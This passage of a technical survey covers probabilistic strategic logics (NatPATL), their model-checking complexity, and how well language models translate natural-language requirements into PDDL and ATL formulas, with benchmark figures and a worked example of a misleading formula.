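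The paper's main example is electronic voting. A voter's list has rules for scanning the ballot, entering a vote, checking its signature, cancelling or confirming the vote, and shredding the receipt. One requirement is that the voter has a list of limited size for finding out, with probability at least 0.9, whether the signature is valid.

The example also shows that the order of the rules matters. The rule for entering a vote applies when the voter has scanned the ballot but not yet voted. This stays true until the voter confirms, so the rule could keep the voter from ever reaching the later rules for checking and confirming. The definition skips rules whose action is unavailable, but this prevents the problem only if the system refuses a second entry.

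The table shows the complexity of checking a formula. NatPATL* allows combinations of temporal operators, as PATL* does.

| Logic | Rules with fixed actions | Rules with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| NatPATL | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | In EXPSPACE |
| NatPATL* | In 2NEXPTIME | In 3EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input, and 3EXPSPACE allows triple-exponential growth. 2NEXPTIME contains the problems solvable in double-exponential time by an algorithm that may guess. For rules with fixed actions, the NatPATL algorithm works much like the one for PATL with fixed choices, except that it guesses rule lists before solving the remaining decision process.

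The table gives the same classes for lists with and without conditions about the past, but the argument is clearer for lists without them. Berthon and colleagues note that an automaton that carries out a list with such conditions can be exponentially larger than the list, so the decision process may also become very large. For NatATL with such conditions, Aruta and colleagues give only a PSPACE upper bound.

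Aruta and colleagues tested only games without probabilities, but the same pipeline could work for games with them. After the language model proposes a list, an existing tool such as PRISM can compute the worst-case probability of damage. If the probabilities are uncertain, the tool can use intervals, as in robust synthesis.

### When the formula is wrong

VITAMIN cannot check whether a formula means what its author intended, so a strategy that achieves the wrong objective can still pass. Dantas and colleagues regard translating requirements into formal language as the main bottleneck in verifying agents. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, kept the original meaning.

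In *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o translated descriptions of tasks such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms into formal problems. Of its translations, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and 94.4 percent described a solvable problem, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. A Gemma 2 model trained on the benchmark had the best result, 34.2 percent.

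The models often added object types that the given planning domain didn't have, probably because similar examples in their training data had them. Many of the errors, including these, had little to do with misunderstanding the task.

Newer models do much better on an easier task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a fixed planning domain and asked them to translate only the goals. Each model handled 92 to 96 percent of 90 goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain, and the correct answer was to say so. The most common error, made 18 times across the six models, was to write a formula for one of these goals anyway. The records agent's owner could run into the same problem by asking for special protection for important customers, because the four states don't record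 which customers are important.

Checking the translation automatically doesn't solve the problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) used a loop much like the one for strategies. A parser, a planner and a language model reviewed each translation, and the program returned any errors for another attempt. The loop often accepted translations that didn't match the reference version, and the same happened with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A translation loop has only the original sentence to check against, without the exact formula that VITAMIN uses to check a strategy.

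The closest evidence for strategic logics comes from *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026). The team had experts write 1,100 requirements, each paired with an ATL or ATL* formula, and connected the resulting translator to VITAMIN. On 218 test requirements, GPT-5.4 translated 85.6 percent correctly when the prompt included examples, and a small fine-tuned model translated 84.4 percent correctly.

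Even these figures depend on which model judges the translations. The judge was Llama 3.3, which agreed with human experts on 82 percent of the translations they checked. When GPT-5.4 is the judge instead, the score for its own translations falls from 85.6 to 63.4 percent, mostly because it rejects harmless name changes.

Some sentences have two correct translations. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" can mean that each rover can do this alone, or that the rovers can do it together. If one rover can stay safe only when another lets it pass, the joint version may be true while the individual one is false.

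An expert can also write a formula that looks right but isn't. As the previous section showed, no strategy for the records agent keeps damage to 1.3 percent of jobs and questions to 5 percent. But this NatPATL formula is true:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≤2 P≤0.013[F damage] ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≤2 P≤0.05[F asked]

Each half may use a different strategy, so always asking can satisfy the first half while always retrying satisfies the second. The owner can find the mistake by having the checker print the strategy for each half, because the two strategies give different instructions for the *error* state.
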